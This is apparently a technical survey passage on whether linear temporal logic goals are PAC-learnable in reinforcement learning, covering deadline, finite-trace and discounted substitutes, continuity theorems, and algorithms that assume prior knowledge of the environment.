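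One could replace the worst case with an average over plausible environments. Suppose that every order of magnitude of p between 10⁻⁹ and 1 is equally likely. A million samples in the mirrored environments would then contain no exit about 30 per cent of the time, and the learner would choose wrongly in about half of those cases. The risk would be roughly 15 per cent, but this figure depends on the assumption about p, which the learner cannot check from the samples. If p were instead known to be at least 0.001, the risk would be practically zero.

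Yang and colleagues sort the ways around the theorem by the requirement each gives up. A designer can choose a finitary goal, or keep the temporal operators but give them a less demanding meaning. A designer who knows something about the environment, such as p_min, can use a guarantee that holds only for environments of that kind. The algorithm can also report whatever ε it has reached when time runs out. Pranav Ashok and colleagues published an algorithm of this type for guarantee properties in 2019, but the ε it reports can be as large as 1, a bound that any policy satisfies.

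## Deadlines, finite traces and discounting as replacements for the infinite goal (2013–2023)

The 2021 theorem applies to LTL with its usual meaning. It does not rule out a PAC guarantee if a designer keeps the operators F, G and U but redefines them so that the distant future counts for less, or for nothing. Researchers studied several such languages between 2013 and 2023. Most of them make the robot's goal learnable but also change which policy is best. LTL over finite traces is learnable only with a further restriction.

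### Deadlines on the operators

The most direct replacement is bounded LTL, in which every "until" has a time window. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) uses it for robot missions, with φ U[k₁,k₂] ψ meaning that ψ comes true at some step from k₁ to k₂ and φ holds until then. The robot's goal with a fifteen-step deadline becomes ¬water U[0,15] goal. This notation is much shorter than ordinary LTL, in which, as Yang points out, "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms, the last of which contains 99 copies of X.

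Every bounded formula is finitary, and adding up its nested deadlines gives the horizon. For example, F≤10 (a ∧ F≤5 b) allows ten steps for a and five more for b, so the first sixteen entries, w[0] to w[15], always determine whether it holds.

### Finite traces of fixed and open length

Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced LTL over finite traces, or LTLf, in 2013. It has the same operators as LTL, but its formulas describe a finite sequence w[0], …, w[n]. F φ means that φ holds at some step up to n, and G φ means that it holds at every step up to n. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next one. The formula F goal ∧ G ¬water is true of a trace that contains the flag and no water.

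Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that G F p and F G p, which differ on infinite traces, both mean on a finite trace that p holds at the last step. If G F p is true, then F p is true at the last step, so p must hold there because no steps follow. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, then F p is true at every step and G p is true at the last one, so both formulas hold. The pendulum's goal F G up therefore requires only that the pendulum be upright when the trace ends, even if it has been spinning throughout.

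Whether an LTLf goal is finitary depends on what ends the trace, because LTLf traces are finite but their length need not be bounded.

If every trace has the same length, say sixteen entries, the goal is finitary and the PAC guarantee applies. Yang notes that this length can be set by the environment or by the goal. Having the environment always stop after H steps is equivalent to having the designer look only at the first H steps.

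If the trace may have any finite length, and the agent succeeds as soon as the trace so far satisfies the formula, the goal is reachability. A finite automaton can read the trace and enter an accepting state whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula, so the agent succeeds by reaching a state of the product MDP in which the automaton accepts. Palasamudram and colleagues treat LTLf goals this way. Reachability is not finitary. In the mirrored environments with the goal F h, every successful trace is finite, but no single H bounds their lengths, so the lower bound from the 2021 proof applies unchanged.

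Leaving the trace length open also changes what some formulas mean. F goal ∧ G ¬water becomes true as soon as the robot reaches the flag without having touched water, because the trace could stop there. It is then equivalent to ¬water U goal (as long as the flag itself is not in water), although the two formulas differ on infinite trajectories. G ¬water alone is true at the first step if the robot starts on dry land, so the robot succeeds without moving.

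### Rewards with memory

Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keep the discounted sum but let the reward depend on the past. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses a simple version that Alberto Camacho and colleagues defined in 2019. It consists of a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀, a function δᵤ that determines the next state from the current state and label, a function δᵣ that assigns a reward to each transition, and a discount factor γ. The score is the discounted sum of these rewards.

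Three states are enough for the robot:

- The machine stays in u₀ while the robot is on dry land and has not reached the flag.
- It moves to u₁, with a reward of 1, when the robot reaches the flag dry.
- It moves to u₂, with no reward, when the robot steps into water.

Once the machine enters u₁ or u₂, it stays there and gives no more reward. A robot that reaches the flag at step n without touching water scores γⁿ, and any other robot scores 0. This is a discounted version of ¬water U goal, because water no longer matters after the robot reaches the flag.

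A machine of this kind also works on Littman and colleagues' example in which no choice of penalty for bad states worked. With γ = 0.8 and a slip probability of p, the action that passes through a bad state has value 0 and the other has value 0.64(1 − p), so the machine ranks them correctly for every p below 1.

However, a success at step n still earns γⁿ instead of 1, so a policy that succeeds early can earn more than one that is more likely to succeed. Yang reports that Camacho and colleagues showed how to translate guarantee and safety formulas exactly into reward machines without discounting, but their learners maximise a discounted sum in practice.

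"Restraining bolts", which De Giacomo and colleagues proposed in 2019, attach rewards to formulas over finite traces. The designer lists pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), and in Yang's description the agent receives rᵢ whenever the trace so far satisfies φᵢ. With the single pair (F goal ∧ G ¬water, 1), the robot receives nothing before it reaches the flag, then 1 at every step until it gets wet, and nothing after that. The reward now encourages the robot to stay dry after reaching the flag. But the robot's score also depends on how many dry steps it collects and how early, and neither affects whether the original formula is satisfied.

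### Operators that expire at random

Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the fixed deadline with a random one. Each temporal operator has its own clock, which rings with probability θ at every step. F_θ a is true if a holds at some step before which the clock has not rung. G_θ a is true if a holds at every step up to and including the one at which the clock rings. The value of a trajectory is the probability, over the clocks, that the formula is true:

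- If a first holds at step n, F_θ a is worth (1 − θ)ⁿ.
- If a first fails at step m, G_θ a is worth 1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ.

Littman and colleagues motivate the change with a small environment. An agent starts in a good state, and its goal is to stay there forever, G good. It has two actions, which can differ in their probability of leaving that state. If one action never leaves and the other leaves with a tiny probability ε, the first has value 1 and the second has value 0, but they look alike in the samples. This is the same difficulty as with the rooms that rarely flood.

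With G_θ good, let v be the value of always choosing an action that leaves with probability ε. At each step the clock rings with probability θ, which ends the task in success. Otherwise the agent has to remain in the good state and faces the same situation again:

v = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)v, which gives v = θ/(θ + (1 − θ)ε)

For θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, v is about 0.991. A learner that cannot tell the two actions apart now loses less than 1 per cent by choosing the wrong one.

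A random deadline also keeps the product small. With a fixed deadline of fifteen steps, the automaton has to count steps. With a geometric deadline it doesn't, because the deadline is equally likely to expire at every step, however long it has been running. In one example, an agent in a grid of 25 cells has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell, and the product has 98 states. When a wall of blue cells partly separates red from green, the best policy goes around the wall to red and then straight through it to green, because blue is forbidden only until the agent reaches red.

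Alur and colleagues find the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL unclear. Yang and colleagues make it precise by translating each formula into ordinary LTL. For each operator they add a proposition e, which is true whenever that operator's clock rings, as determined by independent coin tosses. F_θ φ becomes ¬e U φ, and G_θ φ becomes φ U (φ ∧ e).

The robot's goal F_θ goal ∧ G_θ ¬water has two independent clocks. If the robot first reaches the flag at step n and first gets wet at step m, the formula is worth

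(1 − θ)ⁿ·(1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ)

Yang's thesis also describes a version with one random deadline for the whole task. In that version, a robot that gets wet only after reaching the flag has a lower score, (1 − θ)ⁿ − (1 − θ)ᵐ.

### Discounting the truth value

Discounted LTL has no clocks. Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman introduced it in 2014 for verifying known systems, and Alur and colleagues adapted it to learning. Every formula has a value between 0 and 1, which follows from these rules:

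- ¬φ is worth 1 minus the value of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ is worth the smaller of the two values, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- X_λ φ is worth λ times the value of φ at the next step.
- F_λ φ is worth the largest value of λⁱ·(the value of φ at step i) over all i.
- G_λ φ is short for ¬F_λ ¬φ.

For a single operator, these rules agree with geometric LTL if λ = 1 − θ. F_λ a is worth λⁿ and G_λ a is worth 1 − λᵐ. The two logics differ on conjunctions. Geometric LTL multiplies the values when the clocks are independent, while discounted LTL takes the minimum, so the robot's goal is worth

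min(λⁿ, 1 − λᵐ)

The minimum can produce strange behaviour when the two halves of a goal conflict. Suppose the robot can reach the flag only by crossing one water tile, and λ = 0.99. Every policy has value 0 for the original formula. Under discounted LTL, a robot that crosses at step 1 and reaches the flag at step 2 scores 0.01, because it enters the water so early, and a robot that never crosses scores 0. The best policy waits on dry land until λⁿ has fallen to about one half, then crosses at step 68 and scores about 0.495.

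To time this, the robot has to count steps, and the count grows with λ. At λ = 0.999 it would wait about 693 steps. If a formula uses several discount factors, no finite amount of memory may be enough. Alur and colleagues prove this with an agent that spends a random number k₀ of steps in a starting state. It then moves to a state where p₁ holds, stays there for k₁ steps of its choice, and moves on to a state where p₂ holds forever. For the goal F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂, its score is

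min(λ₁^k₀·(1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀+k₁))

The best k₁ makes the two terms roughly equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best k₁ is about 69 steps for k₀ = 0, 127 for k₀ = 10 and 203 for k₀ = 20. This value keeps growing with k₀, and k₀ has no upper limit, so an optimal agent needs an unbounded counter.

Alur and colleagues show how to build a reward machine with finite memory for any formula that uses a single discount factor λ throughout. The machine's discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's value on every trajectory. Each reward is between 0 and 1 − λ, so the discounted sum is at most 1. For a negation, the machine gives a reward of (1 − λ) − c wherever the original gives c. For φ ∨ ψ, a combined machine runs the machines for φ and ψ side by side and records the difference between their totals. The steps from n onwards can add at most λⁿ to either total, so once one total leads by λⁿ,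 the other can never exceed it and the combined machine drops the trailing machine.

Discounting can also improve on the original goal. If the robot will eventually get wet whatever it does, every policy has value 0 for G ¬water. With λ = 0.99, G_λ ¬water has a value of about 0.91 on a route with a risk of 0.001 per step and about 0.50 on one with a risk of 0.01, so the learner can tell which route is safer.

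### Continuity as a test for learnability

Yang and colleagues turned the idea that the distant future should matter less into a general test. An objective κ is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that

|κ(w) − κ(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ agree on their first H entries

A modulus of continuity is a function m that returns a sufficient H for each ε. They proved that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, in the looser sense that accepts any finite number of samples. The proof reduces the problem to one with a fixed number of steps:

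1. Take the horizon H that belongs to ε/3.
2. Replace κ by an objective κ̃ that looks only at the first H entries. To compute κ̃(w), keep those entries, continue them in some fixed way forever, and apply κ to the result. On every trajectory, κ̃ differs from κ by at most ε/3.
3. Treat the whole history as the state, and pay κ̃ as a single reward at step H.
4. Run a PAC algorithm for H steps, such as ORLC, with tolerance ε/3.

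The learned policy loses at most ε/3 in step 4. It can lose another 2ε/3 because κ̃ may overrate the learned policy and underrate the best one. (The paper uses ε/2 in place of ε/3, which is slightly too large, but the constant does not affect the theorem.)

The resulting bound does not depend on the transition probabilities, but it is enormous. The number of histories of length H is (|S||A|)^H, which exceeds 10³³ for a grid with 25 tiles, five actions and H = 16. The theorem proves that a finite bound exists, but practical learners need algorithms that exploit the structure of a particular objective.

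For discounted reward, the modulus is easy to calculate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two trajectories that agree on their first H entries can differ by at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ)

This is at most ε if H ≥ log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ. For ε = 0.01, that requires 66 steps at γ = 0.9, 917 at γ = 0.99 and 11,508 at γ = 0.999. The reward machine for the robot gives a reward at most once, so its scores can differ by at most γ^H when the first H entries are equal. For the same ε, 459 steps are then enough at γ = 0.99.

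Alur and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable. They choose T ≥ log ε/log λ_max, where λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula, and add the history of labels to the state. For λ_max = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the smallest such T is again 459. Two propositions give about 10²⁷⁶ possible label histories of that length, so this proof too shows that a learning algorithm exists but doesn't provide a practical one.

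For geometric LTL, Yang and colleagues use the fact that the rest of the trajectory is irrelevant once all the clocks ring at the same step. If the robot's two clocks each ring with probability 1/15, they ring together with probability 1/225, and this argument gives H = 1,034 for ε = 0.01. The exact formula for the robot's value gives a much smaller H. If two trajectories agree on their first H entries, their values differ by at most (14/15)^H, so 67 steps are enough.

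### Why a continuous LTL formula is finitary

An ordinary LTL objective takes only the values 0 and 1. If it is uniformly continuous, then for ε = 1/2 there is an H such that any two trajectories that agree on their first H entries have values at most 1/2 apart. Those values must then be equal, so the first H entries decide the formula and it is finitary. Conversely, the horizon of a finitary formula works for every ε, so the objective is uniformly continuous.

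The word "uniformly" makes no difference here. There are finitely many possible entries, so by the Heine–Cantor theorem every continuous objective is uniformly continuous. This theorem plays the role that König's lemma played for finitary formulas.

The formula F goal fails the test because trajectories that reach the flag later and later converge to one that never reaches it, yet each of them has value 1 and the limit has value 0. Under F_λ goal, trajectories that reach the flag at steps 10, 100 and 1,000 have values λ¹⁰, λ¹⁰⁰ and λ¹⁰⁰⁰. These approach 0, the value of never reaching the flag, so the value no longer jumps in the limit.

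### From an oracle to an algorithm

The continuity theorem covers only the number of samples, not the amount of computation. It assumes that the learner has an oracle that returns the exact value of κ for any infinite trajectory. An actual algorithm needs a way to compute both κ̃ and H.

Yang and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for computable objectives. An objective is computable if some program can, for any n, read finitely many entries of the trajectory and output a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the objective's value. Every computable objective is continuous, because entries the program has not read cannot affect its output.

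The learner can use the same program to find H. It starts with H = 1 and runs the program, at the required precision, on every sequence of H entries. If any run requires an entry beyond the end of its sequence, the learner increases H by one and starts again. This search always stops, and the learner can then compute κ̃ and run the algorithm from the first proof. Computable objectives are therefore PAC-learnable even if the learner has to do all the calculation itself.

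The theorem covers reward machines and geometric LTL. It also covers the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues when the discount factors are fixed, but the guarantee then applies to the scheme's own score, not to the probability of satisfying the formula.

For LTL formulas, continuity is also necessary, since non-finitary formulas are not PAC-learnable. For objectives in general it is not. Yang and colleagues give an artificial counterexample with the word

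ŵ = abaabaaab…

in which the blocks of a's get longer and longer. The objective is 0 for this word and 1 for every other. It is discontinuous at ŵ, since a trajectory can agree with ŵ for as long as one likes and then deviate, which changes the value from 0 to 1. But learning it is trivial. In an environment with finitely many states, a Markovian policy has no way to keep track of the growing blocks, so it produces ŵ with probability 0 and has the optimal value of 1. A learner can output any Markovian policy without taking a single sample. A policy with unlimited memory could do worse, because in some environments it can count the a's and produce ŵ exactly.

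Computability is not necessary either. Yang's thesis takes a computable objective and adds a constant that no program can compute. The new objective is not computable, but the learner can ignore the constant because it is the same for every policy. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that resembles the word example, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, objectives known to be PAC-learnable.

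### How the best policy changes

A PAC guarantee for a replacement means that the learned policy is nearly optimal for the replacement, but the policy may still do poorly on the original goal. The table shows scores for four trajectories of the robot, with a discount factor of 14/15, or equivalently clocks that ring with probability 1/15. The reward machine row uses the three-state machine, and all the other rows evaluate F goal ∧ G ¬water.

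| Meaning of the goal | Flag at step 10, always dry | Flag at step 20, always dry | Flag at step 10, water at step 20 | Water at step 5, flag at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LTL | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finite trace of any length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deadline of 15 steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward machine | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Geometric LTL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Discounted LTL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

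In the third column, the robot reaches the flag and then gets wet, and only the original formula gives it no credit. Geometric LTL lowers the robot's score for getting wet. Discounted LTL does not, because it takes the lower of the scores for the two parts of the goal, and here the lower score comes from reaching the flag late.

The last column shows a more serious reversal, where discounted LTL gives 0.29 to a robot that walks through water on its way to the flag and only 0.25 to one that arrives ten steps later but never enters water. Writing the goal as ¬water U_λ goal avoids this, because a robot that enters water before reaching the flag then scores 0.

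Even with the "until" formula, a deadline or discounting can favor a faster route over a more reliable one. Suppose a short route takes the robot to the flag in 10 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it stuck on a dry tile, while a long route always takes it there, dry, in 20 steps. The long route is better for the original goal, with a value of 1 against 0.8. With a fifteen-step deadline, the long route's value drops to 0. With a discount factor λ of 14/15, the short route has a value of 0.40 and the long one 0.25. The long route has the higher discounted value only if λ¹⁰ > 0.8, which requires λ to be above about 0.978.

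Persistence goals can go wrong in a similar way. Under F_λ G_λ up with λ = 0.99, a pendulum that gets upright at step 50, stays up for 200 steps and then falls for good scores higher than one that gets upright at step 100 and never falls. An upright stretch of length m that starts at step n has value λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), so the first pendulum scores 0.52 and the second scores 0.37.

Raising λ reduces these errors but makes learning harder. At λ = 0.99, a route to the flag that fails half the time scores higher than one that always succeeds if the reliable route is at least 69 steps longer. At λ = 0.999, the threshold is 693 steps, but the horizon for ε = 0.01 grows from 459 steps to 4,603. For any λ below 1, there is still an environment where the reliable route is so long that the unreliable one scores higher. Yang's thesis therefore considers sequences of learnable goals that approach the original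 one, and calls the resulting weaker guarantee limit PAC-learnability.

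## Guarantees that need prior knowledge of the environment (2014–2024)

Deadlines and discounting make a goal learnable by changing it, but a designer can also keep the formula and give the learner information about the environment in advance. The 2021 theorem rules out a sample size N that depends only on ε, δ, the formula and the size of the environment. A finite-sample guarantee becomes possible if N may also depend on one number that limits how slow or rare the environment's events are. Researchers proposed four such numbers between 2014 and 2024.

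### The time the best policy needs

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a number they call the ε-state value mixing time. For a policy in the product MDP, let U(v) be the probability of ever reaching, from state v, an end component in which the agent can satisfy the formula forever. Let U(v, t) be the probability of reaching one within t steps. The mixing time is the smallest t such that

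U(v) − U(v, t) ≤ ε for every state v

Here, "mixing time" means the number of steps after which a policy's probability of having succeeded is within ε of its eventual value. The term usually means the time a random process takes to settle into a steady state, which isn't required here. In the mirrored environments with the goal F h, the probability that the best policy has not reached h after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, so for ε = 0.1 the mixing time is 230 steps at p = 0.01 and 2,302 at p = 0.001.

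The learner receives an upper bound T on the mixing time of an optimal policy, so it can treat the infinite goal as a goal with a deadline of T steps, introducing an error of at most ε. The algorithm, a version of RMax, counts a state as known once the learner has tried each of its actions often enough, and treats every unknown state as a success. The best T-step policy in this optimistic model is either nearly optimal or likely to reach an unknown state, which the learner then samples.

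Once every state is known, the estimated transition probabilities are within ε/(|S|T) of the true ones. Over T steps, these errors change the value of any policy by at most ε. The model may therefore overestimate the value of the learned policy by ε and underestimate that of the best policy by ε. The deadline adds a loss of at most ε, so the total loss is at most 3ε. The number of steps needed is polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The size of the automaton does not enter this bound, because every transition probability in the product comes from the original environment.

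Fu and Topcu first tested the algorithm on an environment with eight states, where the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.22445. With T = 15, δ = 0.05 and a total tolerance of 0.01, training took 274,968 steps, although the policy was already optimal after 204,468. With a tolerance of 0.05, training took 55,321 steps and produced a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.22. In the second test, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to keep visiting three regions in order while avoiding obstacles. Each cell was grass, sand, gravel or pavement, and each type of ground had its own slip probabilities. With T = 50, the robot learned an optimal policy in 155,089 steps. The policy changed only four times, once for each type of ground, so the learner apparently pooled its data from cells of the same type.

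Fu and Topcu say the learner discovers during training which transitions are possible, but Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, say it must know them in advance. The earlier example with two options for G F a supports the second view. The first option succeeds half the time. It is best if the second carries any risk q > 0 of falling into the dead end, and the second is best if q = 0. In both cases T = 1, because the best option reaches its end component in one step. T does not measure how long the learner must watch for a fall, but a list of possible transitions would show whether q is zero.

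### The smallest transition probability

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gives a guarantee that requires the learner to know a positive lower bound on p_min and upper bounds on the number of states and the number of actions per state. The learner does not need to know which transitions exist.

For a reachability goal, the learner keeps an upper bound, initially 1, and a lower bound, initially 0, on the probability of success for each action in each state. After trying an action m times, it averages the bounds of the states that followed, and it changes the action's bounds only if the averages differ from them by a clear margin. The number m is large enough that the averages are accurate with high probability. Training stops when the two bounds at the starting state are less than ε apart.

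End components interfere with this scheme, as they did with undiscounted Q-learning. In the charging robot's hall, the upper bound for waiting never falls from 1 to the true value of 0.8. Brázdil and colleagues solve the problem by merging each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of the component. The only actions left in the hall are then the ramp and the ledge, so its upper bound can fall to 0.8. For an LTL formula, the learner also treats the merged state as a target if the component contains a part where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula.

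The learner has no list of transitions, so it finds end components by looking for simulations that keep repeating the same state–action pairs. If a simulation has run for 3i³ steps, the pairs that occurred more than i times probably form an end component, and p_min determines how large i must be. With three states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires a simulation of more than 10³⁶ steps before the learner may merge an end component.

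Their experiments used only a variant that knows all the probabilities. Ten years later, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues rewrote the work as *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) and corrected errors in it. They also reported several problems in the delayed Q-learning paper that the sampling algorithm is based on. They present the sampling algorithm mainly as a proof that such a guarantee is possible.

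Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, made the idea practical with a much simpler test for loops. Suppose an action seems to keep the agent inside a region. If it has any way out, it takes that way with probability at least p_min, so the chance of missing it in n tries is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. This is at most δ if

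n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs to try the action 299 times. If it never leaves the region in those tries, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the action never leads out. A learner can use the same rule to decide when to give up in M₀, the environment in which both actions always lead back to g.

A loop usually contains many actions, and the learner also estimates many probabilities, so the learner has to divide δ among them. Ashok and colleagues give each transition an equal share, counting 1/p_min transitions per action because an action can't have more outcomes than that. With 100 state–action pairs and p_min = 0.01, each share of δ = 0.05 is 0.000005, and the number of tries per action, n, rises from 299 to 1,215. Dividing δ by 10,000 only multiplies n by about four because n depends on the logarithm of δ.

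### An interval that may be empty of information

The learner of Ashok and colleagues also updates its bounds sooner. For each transition it takes the observed frequency and subtracts a margin of error c, where

c = √(ln(1/δ_T) / 2n)

for n tries and an error share of δ_T. The reduced frequencies add up to less than 1. In the lower bound on success, the missing probability counts as failure, and in the upper bound it counts as success.

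Suppose an action leads to the target or to a dead end, each with probability 1/2, and 4 of the first 5 tries end in the dead end. With δ_T = 0.1 the margin is 0.48, so the learner can be confident only that the dead end has probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. The upper bound on the probability of success falls from 1 to 0.68, which is correct even though the sample was misleading. After 500 tries the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues would need more than a billion steps before its first update.

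Training alternates between simulating and recomputing the bounds from scratch. The first round is allowed an error probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, so the total chance of error never exceeds δ. The designer can therefore stop training at any point and get an interval that contains the best achievable probability with confidence at least 1 − δ. This guarantee doesn't limit the interval's width, so with too little data the interval may still be [0, 1], which is correct for every environment. Ashok and colleagues also prove that, for a slightly more cautious version of the algorithm, some schedule of simulations reaches any desired width, but they describe the required number of simulations as infeasibly large.

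They ran the method for 30 minutes on each of 16 combinations of models and goals, some of them two-player games. Given only p_min, the learner produced an interval narrower than 0.1 in 6 cases. In a version of the game Pac-Man with 498 states, it put the probability of a crash between 0.5477 and 0.5564, and the true value is 0.5511. In 5 cases the interval was still [0, 1]. On a model with 272 states where the new method reached a width of 0.17, the algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update.

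The results improved greatly when the learner also knew how many states could follow each action. It could then stop looking for unseen exits once it had seen every possible outcome of an action. The interval was narrower than 0.1 within six minutes in 14 of the 16 cases, and narrower than 0.01 after 30 minutes in 15 of them.

### Knowing the transitions but not their probabilities

A learner can need more than a list of possible transitions, as the following example shows. The learner starts at g. Action a leads to the target h with probability p and to the trap q with probability r, and otherwise leaves the learner at g. Action b leads to h or q with probability 1/2 each. The learner knows all of this except the values of p and r.

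An agent that keeps choosing a eventually leaves g, and it reaches h with probability

p/(p + r)

This is 2/3 if p = 0.000002 and r = 0.000001, and 1/3 if the values are swapped, so a is better than b in the first case and worse in the second. Until the learner sees an exit through a, the data are equally likely in both cases, because p + r is the same. The lower bound from the mirrored environments therefore applies with p + r in place of p, at least for ε below 1/12. For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 770,000 samples.

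Estimating the ratio takes longer. The standard bound requires 185 exits for the estimate to be within 0.1 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, which takes about 62 million samples at a rate of three exits per million. Dividing both p and r by a thousand leaves the value unchanged but multiplies the number of samples by a thousand. A known p_min helps because it limits how long the learner has to wait for each exit.

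One of the additional models that Ashok and colleagues tested was a chain of 41 states with no choice of action. Even with the number of outcomes known, the interval after 30 minutes was still 0.11 to 0.99, while the true value is 0.7.

### The time until behaviour repeats

An agent can take a long time to reach its goal even when p_min is large. Suppose it has to succeed at twenty steps in a row, each with probability 1/2, and returns to the start whenever it fails. Here p_min is 1/2, but the agent needs about 2.1 million steps on average. Perez and colleagues therefore measure time directly, with a quantity that also accounts for rare events.

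If a policy picks its action from the current product state alone, its trajectory eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a trajectory of length T visits every state of some such set twice. For the environment, T is the largest of these values over all such policies.

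This definition includes bad policies, so the learner doesn't need to know which transitions exist. In the example with two options, the policy that takes the second has a recurrence time of about 23,000 steps for q = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1. A learner that knows T therefore knows roughly how long it must watch for a fall.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, also treats unfamiliar actions as successes. It repeatedly computes the best policy in its current model, follows it for T steps and updates the model. An action becomes known after k samples, where

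k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · (|S|T)² / (2ε²)

rounded up, and |S| counts the states of the product. Training ends when the current policy can meet only known actions within T steps. The resulting policy is 6ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps during which the current policy is worse than 9ε-optimal is at most of the order of

|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴

up to logarithmic factors.

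In Perez and colleagues' gridworld experiment, the agent had to visit two cells repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a k of about 71 million for each of the 48 state–action pairs, and the guarantee is only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. In a second experiment, with eight states in a chain, they ran the algorithm 20 times for each of several values of k and found that a small k was typically enough. The bound appears far too cautious for environments like these.

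Someone who knows p_min but not T can use

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

This bound assumes that the agent must pass through every state in one particular order. In the gridworld, where p_min is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion, while the true value of T is 19. Since the sample bound contains T³, the conversion is useful mainly in theory.

### The length of successful trajectories

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, propose the expected conditional distance. For a reachability goal, this is the average length of a policy's trajectories, where a trajectory's length is the step at which it first reaches the target, or 0 if it never does. A policy that first reaches the target at step 10 half the time and otherwise never reaches it has an expected conditional distance of 5. The distance of an environment is the smallest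 value among its optimal policies.

A limit ℓ on this average makes late successes unlikely. If a policy had a probability above ε of first reaching the target after more than ℓ/ε steps, those trajectories alone would push the average above ℓ. The learner can therefore ignore what happens much later. It explores states that it can reach with a reasonable probability within 6ℓ/ε steps, and then plans in the learned model with a horizon of 12ℓ/ε. The expected number of samples is at most of the order of

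|S|⁶|A|ℓ³/ε⁶

up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but for 12 states, 4 actions, ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.1 it is already about 10¹⁶. Svoboda and colleagues report no experiments.

They also prove that some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. In their example, the learner needs about ℓ steps on average to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a trap. Until it gets there, it can only guess which action is which. With probability at least δ, it outputs at least ½(1 − 2δ)(ℓ − 2) bad policies. This holds even if the learner knows which states can follow which, but not which action leads where.

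The table compares the four quantities in three small environments, with ε = 0.1 where a tolerance is needed. For G F a, the last column gives the distance to the region where the agent can satisfy the formula forever.

| Environment | Value mixing time | p_min | Recurrence time | Expected conditional distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored pair, goal F h, p = 0.001 | 2,302 | 0.001 | about 2,300 | 1,000 |
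| Twenty successes in a row | about 4.8 million | 0.5 | about 4.8 million | about 2.1 million |
| Two options, goal G F a, q = 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | about 23,000 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the first and last quantities are tiny because they describe only the best policy. Describing only the best policy is enough for reachability, since the learner can recognise the target on reaching it. For LTL in general, the learner must also find out where the formula can hold forever. Svoboda and colleagues extend their result to LTL only if the possible transitions are known. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, apply the same distance to games between two opposing players.

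### Who could know these numbers?

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a learner typically knows none of these quantities. It cannot obtain them by sampling either, because the smallest probability may belong to a transition it has never seen. Suppose a designer sets p_min to 0.01, but a loop has an exit with probability 0.0001. Under the rule above, the learner makes 299 tries and misses the exit in 97 per cent of cases. It then reports a 95 per cent confidence interval that may be completely wrong.

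Svoboda and colleagues raise the same objection to p_min and mixing times, but consider their own parameter, ℓ, exempt. The user chooses ℓ as a preference, and the guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies whose distance is at most ℓ. The guarantee holds in every environment, but if ℓ is too small, it no longer concerns the original goal. In the mirrored environments with p = 0.000001, the best policy reaches h with probability 1 and has a distance of a million. With ℓ = 100, the best permitted policy reaches h with probability only about 0.014, so for ε = 0.1 every permitted policy is good enough. The limit then acts much like a deadline. To get a guarantee for F h itself, the user has to know that ℓ must be at least a million.

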